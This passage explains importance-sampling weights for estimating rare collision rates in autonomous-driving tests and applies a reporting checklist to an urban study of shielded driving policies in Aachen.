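Suppose the car ahead brakes extremely hard in one real run out of 10,000, and the test makes it do so in half of all runs. Each hard-braking test run then has a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$. If 40 of 1,000 test runs end in a collision, all after hard braking, the estimated collision rate is $40\times0.0002/1000=0.000008$. Ordinary testing would produce one such collision in about 125,000 runs on average. But if real drivers brake this hard twice as often as assumed, the true rate is twice as high.

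### A reporting checklist

The right-hand column applies the checklist to the urban study by Krasowski and colleagues.

| What to report | Urban study in Aachen |
|---|---|
| Number of runs and of separately trained policies | Yes, with one shielded policy per site |
| Upper bound on the collision rate | No, but the counts give 0.5 to 1.0% per site |
| Reason for each exclusion, and how many runs it removed | Reasons only |
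| Fault rule, and collisions of every kind | An example of the rule, and at-fault collisions only |
| Goal-reaching rate and time per trip | Goal-reaching rate only |
| Hours and kilometres driven | No |
| Number of vetoes, and share of time under the fallback | No |
| Source of the other road users' behavior | Yes, recorded traffic that does not react |
| Every assumption, with its numerical limit | Yes for acceleration and sensing |
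| Results when each assumption fails | No |
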